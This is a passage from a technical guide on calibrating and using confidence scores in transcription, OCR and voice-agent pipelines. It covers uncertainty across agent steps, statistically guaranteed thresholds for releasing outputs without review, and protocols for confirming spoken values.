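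How well confidence scores work also depends on how the pipeline calculates them. In the Parkinson's study, when Whisper's transcripts were corrected, one setting of the entropy formula gave the lowest WER on the shared material, 4.19%, but raised the WER on TORGO from 8.64% to 15.40%. Another setting gave 4.45% on the shared material and 8.51% on TORGO. A team that tunes its scores on one kind of recording therefore has to test them on the others.

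An edit makes the old score invalid. If the recogniser gives "forxa" a confidence of 0.40 and a corrector changes it to "forxiga", the 0.40 still describes "forxa". In *ProGRes* (2024), a language model writes a new candidate, and the system ranks it against the recogniser's own candidates by plausibility and fit to the audio. The recogniser could measure the new candidate's fit by calculating how well it predicts that text from the recording, but *ProGRes* reuses the score of the recogniser's best candidate. If the new text changed "fifteen" to "fifty", it would get the audio score calculated for the text with "fifteen".

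Measuring the fit again is better, and Naderi and colleagues suggest it as a next step. The new score still includes the recogniser's estimate of which words are likely, so a recogniser biased towards common doses may give a high score to a common dose that nobody said.

Finally, a language model may not use the confidence scores it receives. The agents that Dip and colleagues tested mostly used a wrong count even when a warning came with it. A team can check its own corrector by swapping the scores of two words in the same transcript. If the edits stay the same across many swaps, the model is probably not using the scores.

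### Calibrating scores on held-out data

To calibrate a recogniser, a team compares its confidence scores with its accuracy on recordings not used for training or tuning. The example below applies this standard method to invented numbers. Someone has transcribed 1,000 words of ward dictation by hand and grouped them by the recogniser's score.

| Score | Words | Average score | Correct | Share correct |
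|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.97 | 658 | 0.94 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 180 | 0.81 | 135 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 80 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Below 0.50 | 40 | 0.42 | 14 | 0.35 |

The recogniser is overconfident in every group. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of words in each group:

0.70 × 0.03 + 0.18 × 0.06 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.07 = 0.043

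The simplest correction is to replace each score with the share of words in its group that were correct, so that "fifteen" at 0.60 becomes 0.50. Isotonic regression makes a finer correction by fitting a series of steps that may rise with the score but never fall. Either way, the team should check the new scores on a second set of recordings. Small groups need particular care because, with only 80 words, the true share behind the 0.50 could easily be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61.

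Of the 153 wrong words in the table, 42 scored 0.90 or more, so a corrector limited to low-scoring words would miss over a quarter of the errors. A single table can also hide poor calibration for one type of word. Suppose that 70 of the 700 words in the top group are numbers and that only 56 of these are correct. The numbers are then right 80% of the time and the other words about 96%, but all of them receive a calibrated score of 0.94. Doses, drug names and negations therefore need their own tables.

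Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Scores of 0.85 for every word in this sample would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find an error. Recalibration also can't improve how the scores rank words by confidence. If "trained" scores higher than "apple", isotonic regression can make the two scores equal but can't reverse their order.

When the confidence scores rank words poorly, the team needs a better scorer. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper to take a recording and its transcript and return a score for each word. They compared it with a small separate program that estimates confidence from features of the recogniser's output. The smallest Whisper did about as well as that program on familiar data and better on eight unfamiliar datasets, and a large Whisper did better than the program on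 all of them. Because this scorer takes the transcript as an input, it could in principle score a corrector's new words, though a team would have to test it on edited text first.

### Confidence across a longer chain

A score has to keep its meaning as it moves from stage to stage. Xia and colleagues sort the research on this by where a signal of uncertainty ends up. It can stay inside a single request to a model (P1), pass to another component of the system (P2), or reach people and organisations (P3). They describe each signal by what it is about, what decision it serves, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. Three kinds of failure follow when these details go missing:

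- **Semantic drift:** the number changes meaning when it changes form. One stage turns 0.60 into the label "low", and the next turns "low" into 0.20.
- **Object drift:** a score for one thing becomes a score for another. A stage reads the 0.60 for "fifteen" as confidence in the whole order. The borrowed score in *ProGRes* is a case of this.
- **Role mismatch:** a score serves a decision it can't support. A score may be good enough to choose which words to check first, but not to decide which orders need no check.

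None of these three failures is a calibration error, so all of them can occur even when a confidence score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated. The taxonomy describes systems, and Xia and colleagues did not measure how often each failure occurs.

Multiplying the scores from several stages can give the wrong overall figure, because the result depends on whether the stages fail on the same inputs, which can't be determined from the separate scores. If a recogniser and a drug lookup each get 90% of orders right, the product is 81%. But if both fail on the same mumbled orders, 90% come out right, and if they never fail on the same order, 80% do.

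*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B in a simulated household. A step counted as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong steps, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. More runs than predicted were free of mistakes because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

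Those products came from measured success rates. Multiplying the agent's own stated confidence usually works less well, because any overconfidence compounds. On chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where the errors were measurably linked, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the overestimate as the link did. A team that wants to multiply scores should therefore calibrate each stage first.

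Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, calculate the uncertainty that a step inherits. For the decision yₜ at step t, they add two parts:

uncertainty = H(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) + Σ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁…yₜ₋₁)

The first part is the entropy of the current decision given the earlier ones. The second is the sum of the mutual information between the current decision and each earlier one. Suppose a stage has to work out how many tablets make up fifty milligrams. It will be quite certain of its answer, so the first part is small. But a different dose would have led to a different answer, so doubt about the dose should carry over to the tablet count.

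Calculating the second part exactly would require exploring every path the agent might have taken. *UProp* instead samples ten complete runs. At each step, it samples ten possible decisions, follows one of them, and measures how much the others differ from it. If the decisions are nearly the same, little uncertainty carries over to the next step.

Duan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the result predicts failure. AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. *UProp* averaged 0.771 across five models on tasks in a Linux system and 0.628 on questions that take several steps to answer. The best simpler method, which averages the entropy of the steps, scored 0.748 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part of *UProp* lowered the score on the Linux tasks by 0.04 to 0.07.

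This is a modest gain for a lot of extra computation, since each step requires about 100 sampled decisions where a normal run needs one. The simpler methods used the same samples in the test but don't depend on them as heavily. A team also can't do ten complete runs if a step files an order or sends a message, unless it has a test copy of the system. *UProp* is particularly weak with numbers because it compares decisions by the similarity of their text. It would treat "give 15 mg" and "give 50 mg" as almost the same decision, since they differ in only two characters.

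Asking the agent how confident it is uses far fewer resources. Lin and colleagues did this at every step, asking for the probability that the final result would be right. On 300 questions that required searching for facts, Qwen2.5-32B understated its chances by 0.17 on average at the first step and overstated them by 0.32 at the sixth. The overall calibration error of 0.125 combined these opposite errors. Recalibrating all the steps together reduced it to a very low 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence in the late steps.

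Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly than Qwen (71.7% versus 65.7%), but it was not better calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step.

Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a predictor that used only the current step number. On the search questions, Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.591 and the step number 0.562, too small a difference to be sure of. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number, though its probabilities were much less accurate. In the household tasks, where failing runs tend to take more steps, the step number was the better predictor for both models tested. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be higher in the runs that failed. Recalibration turned it into a nearly constant 0.11, which had a calibration error of zero but was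 useless as a warning.

The agents were also confident when they first went wrong. At the first wrong step of a household run, stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama. Only 10% and 8% of those runs, respectively, still succeeded. These are not transcription pipelines, and larger models may do better at the household tasks. Still, a builder who plans to rely on a model's stated confidence should first show that it beats a simple baseline, such as the step number or, in a speech pipeline, the recogniser's own score.

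### A record for each field

The pipeline can avoid many of these problems by storing a small record alongside each field that could change an action. In this example, the recogniser wrote "fifteen" and a text-only corrector changed it to "fifty".

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | 50 mg |
| Raw reading | "fifteen" |
| Alternatives | "fifty" (recogniser's score 0.40) |
| Score | 0.60 from the recogniser, for the raw reading; 0.50 after calibration on ward dictation |
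| Source location | order-1182.wav, 0.4 to 0.9 seconds |
| Edited by | text corrector, "fifteen" to "fifty" |

The record now shows the next stage that the corrector chose the reading the recogniser had scored lower, and anyone can check which reading is right by playing half a second of audio. The score entry states what it refers to and where it came from, which guards against the drift that Xia and colleagues describe. If the corrector writes a word that was not among the alternatives, the record should leave that word's score empty until the recogniser or another scorer has checked it against the audio, because a default of 1.00 would look like certainty.

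The same record works for other inputs. For a scanned page, the location is the page number and the word's position on the page. For a tool result, the location is the call, the time, and the date of the underlying measurement. A vision-language model produces no raw reading, so the record can hold a second program's reading of the same spot instead.

Later stages should add to the list of edits and never overwrite the raw reading. Using ordinary code to carry the record from stage to stage is also safer, because a language model copying it could change "fifteen" to "fifty" in the record too, and the record would then match the error.

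## Deciding which outputs to release without review

Once each field has a calibrated score, a pipeline can release the fields that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors do, how much work reviews take, and how much evidence there is that the released fields are right.

### When a review is worth its cost

In the hospital example, there was a 14% chance that "fifty" was wrong. Suppose a wrong dose costs $500 on average and a review costs $5. Releasing the field without review has an expected cost of 0.14 × $500 = $70, so the review is well worth it.

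In general, let q be the probability that the field is correct, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × L > c

which is the same as q < 1 − c/L. With these costs, the threshold is 1 − 5/500 = 0.99, so a person should check every field that is less than 99% likely to be correct.

This assumes that reviewers catch every error. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds r, the probability that a field is still wrong after review. A review then costs c + r × L, and the condition becomes q < 1 − r − c/L. If one reviewed field in 200 is still wrong, the threshold falls to 98.5%, because review prevents fewer errors.

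Each kind of field needs its own threshold. If a wrong room number costs only $20 to sort out, the threshold is 75%. A field isn't worth checking if an error in it costs less than the $5 review.

The rule only works with calibrated scores. In the invented sample of ward dictation from the previous section, no word scored above 0.94 after calibration, so a 99% threshold would send every word to a person. A ward may not have the staff for that. Lonkar therefore chooses the threshold under two limits, one on errors and one on the share of outputs that people can review. If no threshold meets both, the system isn't ready to release anything without review.

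### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of outputs released without review, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The ward sample had 1,000 words, 153 of them wrong, and gives these figures:

| Release words scored at least | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 6.0% |
| 0.70 | 88% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 96% | 13.2% |
| 0 (release everything) | 100% | 15.3% |

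Selective risk and coverage mean little without each other. A system that releases one correct word and withholds the other 999 has a selective risk of zero but a coverage of only 0.1%.

Selective risk is an average, whereas the cost rule applies to each field separately. A batch with a selective risk of 1% can include some fields that are only 80% likely to be right, if most of the others are nearly certain to be right. Under the cost rule, a person should still check those less certain fields.

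Some targets are impossible to meet at high coverage, however good the score. Suppose a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target for selective risk is α. The best possible score would withhold only wrong outputs. If it withholds a share a, the error rate among the rest is (μ − a) / (1 − a), and this is at most α only when

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this minimum before anything else. It is 14.4% for the ward sample with a 1% target. Real scores also cause many correct outputs to be withheld, so the actual share withheld will be higher, often much higher.

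### How a threshold gets a guarantee

The selective risk of 6.0% comes from 700 words, and another 700 would give a different figure. To claim that the true error rate is below some limit, a team can use a test based on the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any number of errors in a sample:

1. Set the target (say, under 1% error) and the confidence (say, 95%) before looking at any results.
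2. Take outputs that played no part in training the reader or in building and calibrating the score. Have people establish the correct values from the page or the recording.
3. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
4. For the strictest threshold, count the released outputs and the errors among them. Calculate how likely it would be to see that few errors if the true error rate were 1%. If the probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes.
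5. Test the next threshold in the same way, stop at the first failure, and use the last threshold that passed.

With no errors, the calculation in step 4 is short. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance that n released fields are all correct would be 0.99ⁿ. This has to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 released fields without an error to claim an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence. If there is one error, it needs 473 fields, and if there are two, it needs 628. To claim an error rate under 0.1%, it needs 2,995 fields without an error. Withheld fields don't count, so at 50% coverage the team has to label about 600 fields to get 299 released ones.

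The order in step 3 matters because a team that tries many thresholds and picks the best-looking one may choose one that looks safe only by chance. With the fixed order, the team can make a false claim only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. The team could instead use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With 120 thresholds, each would need at least 775 released fields with no errors to pass.

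Conformal risk control is a family of methods that set a threshold from held-out data without assuming anything about how the score works. A simple version, the add-one rule, picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + errors) / (1 + released) ≤ target

With 9 errors among 99 released fields, the rule adds 1 to both counts, as if the next field will be wrong. The result is 10/100, which just meets a 10% target. This rule needs much less data than the binomial test, but its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate at or below the target on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the error rate at any one threshold may well exceed the target.

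### A gate for handwritten land records

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter test to scanned land registers, where one wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record. The government in Bangladesh now uses the system. A person looks at every page, but pages on which every field scores at least 0.99 get only a quick check. Of the index pages from 15 villages that were not in the training data, 52.8% qualified for the quick check, and 99.3% of those were completely correct (all but 19 of 2,702).

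The developers chose 0.99 after seeing some of the test villages, so they also set thresholds using only 14 other villages. The lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on those 14 was 0.965. On the test villages, it passed 70.2% of pages, but only 98.7% of those pages were correct. A binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction gave a stricter threshold of 0.989, which passed fewer pages (54.5%) but raised accuracy to 99.2%.

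In 5 of the 15 villages, however, fewer than 99% of the passed pages were correct. The calculation treats pages as independent, but pages from one village share handwriting and register style, so errors cluster in the hard villages. Munim and colleagues found no rule that reached 99% in every village and still passed a useful share of pages. They advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing the pages that got only a quick check.

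### Three ways to break the promise

Fields on the same document are also not independent. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, August 2026) measured the effect of this and two other faults in the usual procedure. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the OCR text of 800 receipts, and only 49.0% were right. Each field's score combined several signals, such as the model's stated confidence, its consistency over three runs, and whether the value could be found on the receipt. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting a threshold on one half with a target of 10% error and measuring the error on the other half.

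The first fault is counting fields as if they were independent. One blurred receipt can cause errors in several fields, so ten fields from one receipt provide less information about the error rate than ten fields from ten receipts. The design effect measures this, and dividing the number of fields by it gives the equivalent number of independent fields. Gurram found design effects between 1.84 and 2.45 on the receipts and two collections of forms. A team that needs 299 independent fields would therefore need roughly 550 to 730 actual fields. On the receipts, the add-one rule gave an average error of 10.5%, only slightly above the target, but half of the 40 thresholds gave errors above 10%. When Gurram set separate thresholds for many small groups of fields, the average error rose to 12.2%.

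The second fault is to fit the score and set its threshold on the same fields. The score then fits quirks of those fields, so it separates right from wrong better on them than on new ones. With a flexible machine-learned score, this released 41.6% of fields at 12.7% error, against a promised 10%, and 95% of the thresholds gave error above the target. When Gurram fitted the score on some receipts and set the threshold on others, coverage fell to 26.6% and error to 9.2%. The same mistake did little harm with a simple five-parameter score (10.5% error), so a team may not notice it until it switches to a more flexible one.

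The third fault is a score with many ties. A bug in Gurram's software set one signal to zero for every field. The other signals took only a few values, so many fields had identical scores. A threshold has to release all the fields in a tie or none of them. The smallest group that any threshold could release had 245 fields, 11.4% of them wrong, so no threshold could pass a test for a 10% error rate. When Gurram zeroed the same signal in an earlier, intact set of results, the coverage that could be guaranteed fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. Confidence scores stated by the models themselves are prone to ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values for more than 5,000 fields. A team should count the distinct values of its score before setting a threshold, and add a finer signal if there are few.

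### Levels of guarantee

Gurram then compared procedures with different guarantees, all with a 10% target. The guarantees at levels 3 and 4 hold with 90% confidence. From level 2 on, each procedure sorts the fields into three groups by how clearly the value can be located on the receipt and sets a separate threshold for each group.

| Level | Promise | Coverage | Error among released | Thresholds over 10% |
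|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learned score | Error at most 10% on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 2. Simple score | Error at most 10% on average | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| 3. Binomial test | Error at most 10% in each group, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 3, corrected | The same, with the number of fields divided by the design effect | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 4. Test by document | Average error per document at most 10%, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

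At level 1, nearly half the thresholds exceeded 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average, but a hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for a year gets only one of those 40 outcomes. Level 3 addresses this but assumes that the fields are independent, which they aren't. The corrected version is easier to defend and reduces coverage by only 3 points.

Level 4 is the only level whose assumption fits documents, but it releases almost nothing. In 19 of the 40 divisions, it found no acceptable threshold. It also limits a different quantity, because it counts a receipt with one released field as much as a receipt with twenty. A sample of 800 receipts is barely enough for a guarantee that accounts for the grouping of fields.

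These coverages look low partly because the task was hard. With 51% of the fields wrong, even a perfect score would allow at most 54.4% of them to be released under a 10% error target. On a set of scanned forms where 67.6% of the fields were right, the level 1 procedure released 49.1% at 9.3% error. Coverage was also much lower under a stricter target of 5%, where a version of level 1 released 12.4% of the receipt fields and level 3 released 4.7%.

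The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. Three people checked 149 of the released fields and found 2 wrong, or 1.3%, although the automatic labels gave an error rate of 9.7%. Gurram explains that the automatic labels were too strict, since 21% of the receipt values they marked as errors were correct. That alone would reduce 9.7% only to about 7.7%, so wrong labels may be more common among released fields than elsewhere. Labels that are too lenient would be worse, because the threshold would release more errors than the guarantee allows. Lonkar counts a critical value as an error if nothing visible on the page supports it, even if the value happens to be right, so lucky guesses can't make a gate look safer than it is.

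### Financial documents

Better scores raise coverage without loosening the target. Researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC built one for invoices and order forms, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, published in September 2026. A VLM reads the fields, and a separate program scores each value on three kinds of evidence:

- **Reading:** how sharp the image is at that spot, and whether an OCR program reads the same text there.
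- **Layout:** whether the value sits where that field usually sits on similar documents from the past.
- **Validation:** whether the value has the right format, whether the amounts add up, and whether a second VLM gives the same value.

A learned model combines these into one probability, and a test like the one above sets the threshold. When the two VLMs disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score. The table shows how many fields the system could release on three public collections while keeping the measured error within the target. The last column is for the VLMs' own stated confidence, listing Qwen3.6-27B first and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite second.

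| Documents | Released at ≤5% error | Released at ≤10% error | Stated confidence only, ≤10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 1.6% / 0.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 0.1% / 7.0% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 2.9% / 0.1% |

Stated confidence was nearly useless because the VLMs often reported high confidence in wrong values. Running the same model five times and measuring how well its answers agreed was no more useful. Jin and colleagues explain that many of the errors are systematic, so the model repeats them every time, as Marker did with the inquiry report.

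On the synthetic invoices, a better score could hardly have increased the share of readings released without review. Gemini read 63.9% of those fields correctly, so no score would have let the system release more than 71.0% of Gemini's readings at 10% error. The system released 70.5% before it used the second VLM. The real invoices are a better guide to practice, and half of their fields still went to a person.

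However, the scoring rules accept any date with the right month and year, so 15 March 2026 counts as a correct reading of 12 March 2026. Some wrong due dates therefore count as correct, both in the table and in the labels used to set the threshold. A bank that adopts the method would need stricter labels for dates.

### Shifted images

Jin's system needs past documents and labelled fields to learn from. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that needs neither. It treats the vision-language model (VLM) as frozen, meaning the user can't retrain it or look inside it. The method gives the VLM five versions of a cropped image of a word: the original and four that are slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. It discards answers that are too long to fit in the image. It then releases the most common answer if at least three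 answers remain, at least half of them agree exactly, and the others are not too different.

The table gives results on two standard sets of photographed words, IIIT5K first and ICDAR 2013 second, with CER in percent.

| Model | Coverage | CER if everything is released | CER among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 89.5% / 89.0% | 110.5 / 147.4 | 8.4 / 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 94.9% / 93.0% | 7.4 / 20.1 | 3.7 / 3.7 |
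| GLM-OCR | 95.7% / 96.2% | 6.3 / 3.3 | 4.0 / 2.3 |

The improvement for LLaVA-Phi3 is so large because the model sometimes produces far more text than the image contains, and the controller stops nearly all of these outputs. The controller is much less effective against ordinary misreadings. On IIIT5K, only 76.7% of the answers it released from LLaVA-Phi3 were exactly right. For GLM-OCR, the most accurate of the three models, the controller was only slightly better than a plain confidence threshold at about the same coverage (4.0 against 4.4, and 2.3 against 3.2).

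A silent repair will often pass this test. If a VLM writes "dentist" for "denturist" because "dentist" is the more common word, moving the image by a few pixels probably won't change its answer. The method also takes 4.5 times as long as a single reading. It offers no statistical guarantee, although a team could run the binomial test on the outputs the method releases.

### Probes of internal states

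If a model is open, a team can look for signs of uncertainty in its internal activity. In *Reading Between the Lines* (November 2025), Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two VLMs to predict whether an answer about text in an image or video was right. In the best version, each layer of the VLM had its own probe, and the five most accurate probes voted on whether to release the answer.

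On OCRBench v2, a broad test of reading from images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would get about 56% of the questions wrong if it answered them all. According to Yao and colleagues' scores, the probes released about 41% of its answers, and about 22% of those were wrong. Across both models and four tests, the probes released between about 30% and 68% of answers, and between 21% and 36% of those were wrong. The probes separate right from wrong answers better than the model's output probabilities do, but these error rates are far too high for release without review. A probe's output would be more useful as one more signal in a combined score.

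Probes also depend heavily on their training data. The Qwen probes trained on charts, maps and web pages made the right decision for 76% of the answers in that test, but only 54% on average in the other three tests.

### New documents, changed models and severe errors

Every guarantee in this section assumes that future outputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the error rate among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adaptive thresholds failed just as often. A monitor that received the correct answer for every output, including the withheld ones, correctly certified none of the 16 cases.

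A score can lose its calibration even if it still ranks the fields well. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, built a score whose top band was 99.1% accurate on the original documents. On receipts, the score still separated right from wrong values well, but its probabilities were miscalibrated, and recalibration reduced the calibration error by 89%. The ranking can also get worse. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) reports that one of the best confidence measures ranked answers less well in Chinese than in English for four of five models. In Jin's system, the layout evidence adds little for a page with an unfamiliar layout, so the page's fields should score lower and go to a person. Sending fields to a person is a sensible default for any new type of document until the team has labelled enough examples to repeat the test.

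Changing the model has the same effect as changing the documents. Gurram set new thresholds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B and ran the level 3 and 4 procedures on receipts from the same collection. Both models' stated confidence was less informative than that of Claude Sonnet 5. The error stayed within the limit, but coverage fell to 0.5% or less. An old threshold carried over to a new model has no guarantee. Smaller changes matter too. Munim and colleagues raised the field score of one version of their model by about 3 points just by giving it higher-resolution pages. A team should therefore record the model version, prompt and image settings with each threshold, and repeat the test when any of them changes. If an outside provider can update the model without notice, the team can detect a change only by regularly checking randomly chosen released fields.

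A batch can meet its overall error limit and still contain rare but severe errors. Suppose that 2% of the released fields are doses and that one dose in five is wrong. These errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the batch can meet a 1% limit. Lonkar proves that no weighted average can rule this out, and asks for a separate limit on each kind of critical field, such as amounts, identifiers and minus signs. For 95% confidence that five such limits all hold, each kind of field needs 459 released examples without an error, compared with 299 for a single limit.

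Another approach is to weight errors by their size. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) measures error in dollars instead of counting wrong items, so a mistake in a large payment counts for more than one in a small payment. A few large amounts can then dominate the result, and a sample that misses them gives a poor estimate of the risk.

For the most expensive errors, the threshold from the cost rule may be impossible to verify. If a wrong dose costs $50,000 and a review still costs $5, the rule releases only fields that are at least 99.99% likely to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of released doses are wrong, a hospital would need to label about 30,000 of them and find no errors. Few hospitals could do that, so having a person check every dose is simpler.

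## Asking the speaker instead of guessing

When a field scores too low for release, someone has to go back to the page or the recording. In a live conversation, the speaker is still on the line and can settle the matter. Suppose a doctor phones in the order for fifteen milligrams, and the voice agent taking the call can't tell "fifteen" from "fifty". It has several ways to find out, and each costs the caller something:

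- It can ask the doctor to repeat the dose. This is quick and helps if a noise covered the word, but if the two words simply sound alike, the agent may mishear it again.
- It can ask for the dose digit by digit, or for a name letter by letter. "One five" is hard to confuse with "five zero", but spelling out an email address takes a while, and some letters sound alike too.
- It can read the value back. The doctor only has to listen, but also has to notice any mistake and correct it.
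- It can ask for confirmation before it files the order. This costs the doctor one word, which a busy person may say without thinking.

Some builders decide in advance when a model should ask rather than guess. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, uses a prompt that tells agents to ask callers to spell names, email addresses and ID numbers, and to always ask for the spelling after a failed identity check.

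What to ask can also depend on the cause of the doubt. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, distinguish errors caused by bad sound from errors on clearly spoken words that the recogniser doesn't know, such as rare names. They trained small detectors for each kind. For bad sound, a language model asks the user to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. For an unknown word, it asks for a spelling or an explanation, since repeating the word wouldn't help. Another detector looks for words the recogniser dropped, which have no confidence score because they aren't in the transcript. It found 56% of these gaps on average, but only 24% in echoing rooms. With up to three rounds of questions, the system cut the word error rate by up to 31%. But the users were simulated. A language model that knew what the user meant wrote the replies, and a speech synthesiser read them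 in one clear voice.

### Models that guess when they could ask

Language models that take audio directly don't reliably ask when they should. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used silence or noise to mask the part of each recording that contained the answer, so that even a human listener could not have known the answer. A response scored 1 if it asked about the missing part, 0.5 if it was a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 otherwise. On short conversational questions, Gemini 2.5 averaged 63.0 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 25.4. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the intact questions correctly but scored only 1.0 on the masked ones. On longer recordings, Gemini's score dropped to 11.2. These models are now old, but the results show that accuracy on clear recordings doesn't reliably predict what a model does when a word is missing.

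*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (November 2026) suggests that results on synthetic speech may not hold for natural speech. Pipelines with a separate transcription stage seemed able to recognise that a recording did not contain the answer, but only when the speech was synthetic. On natural speech, both these pipelines and the direct-audio models failed, and an instruction to abstain did not fix this. Most of the evidence on clarifying questions comes from simulated callers, so real callers may get worse results.

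### Exact values over the phone

The most detailed test of asking is *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, September 2026), in which voice agents called simulated people whose records were missing a value. The agent asked for the value, could check it, and had one chance to submit it exactly right. The simulated people were fully cooperative, spelling accurately when asked and correcting any wrong read-back.

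There were 200 tasks, 20 for each of ten kinds of value. Each agent did every task in three sound conditions: ordinary sound; heavy noise with muffling and dropouts; and speech with interruptions, interjections and restarts. A task counted as a robust success only if the agent got it right in all three.

A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the tasks themselves were easy. The voice agents' robust success rates were 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 15% for GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal reasoning, 20% for GPT-Realtime-2 with very high reasoning, and 41% for Grok Voice. Across these four set-ups, the rate varied widely with the kind of value. It was 60% for dates, 47% for phone numbers, 43% for times, 30% for people's names, 25% for codes, 18% for properties, 10% for addresses, 8% for email addresses, 3% for invented names and 2% for medications.

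The next table shows what happened to the values that agents first captured. A check means a read-back or a request to spell.

| Agent | First capture wrong | Wrong captures checked | Correct captures checked | Checked errors that ended correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, very high reasoning | 69% | 66% | 50% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65% | 64% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok Voice | 42% | 94% | 96% | 24% |

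GPT and Gemini checked wrong values with the caller somewhat more often than correct ones, so their checks were partly targeted at errors. Grok checked nearly everything. But checking often failed to fix the error. Of every 100 values, GPT got 69 wrong at first, checked about 46 of those and ended up with about 12 of them right. About 33 values stayed wrong despite a check, compared with at most 23 that it never checked. Better handling of the caller's answer would help more than better detection of doubtful values.

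Ray and Barres report that agents often kept an error or replaced it with a newly invented value. Among 347 values that agents first got wrong, the share that ended correct was 10% without any check, 26% after a read-back alone, 24% after spelling alone and 35% after both. The agents decided when to check, so easier values may have received different checks from harder ones. These figures therefore don't prove that using both methods caused the improvement.

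A test of a fixed protocol gives stronger evidence, because the same agents did the same tasks with and without it. Under the protocol, agents asked for the value, had the caller spell it or read it back, corrected it if necessary, and submitted it only after getting confirmation. This raised robust success by 14 to 31 percentage points, to between 37% and 54%, and added 21 to 28 seconds per call. Under the rule for when a review is worthwhile, confirming a dose justifies taking that much of a doctor's time, but confirming a choice of music does not.

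The protocol improved GPT's robust success more than extra reasoning did. More reasoning raised it from 15.0% to 20.0% without the protocol but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% with the protocol. The same agent could also pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. In three runs in ordinary sound with the protocol, GPT with very high reasoning passed 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% of the tasks, but it passed only 51.5% of them in all three. A team that tests each value once will therefore overestimate how reliable its agent is.

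The 2% for medications is alarming for a hospital, although the agents had no list of drug names to consult. A hospital's agent could compare what it heard with the hospital's list, and should then ask "Did you say Forxiga?" rather than silently choose the closest name.

Read-backs may also work less well with real callers. The test's simulated caller did not use speech recognition to hear the agent, so a mispronounced read-back could not mislead it. But 2.1% to 4.1% of the agents' utterances had a clear speech defect. Bogavelli and colleagues found similar errors with EVA-Bench (May 2026), a test suite that also scores the agent's voice. For example, GPT-Realtime-1.5 read the policy number PDZP6L aloud as PBZP6L. If an agent stores one code but says another, the caller may confirm the spoken code while the agent keeps the stored one.

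### Several values in one call

Many calls need more than one value, and a single error can spoil the whole call. If each value is right 77% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is:

- one value: 0.77, or 77%
- two values: 0.77² = 0.59, or 59%
- three values: 0.77³ = 0.46, or 46%

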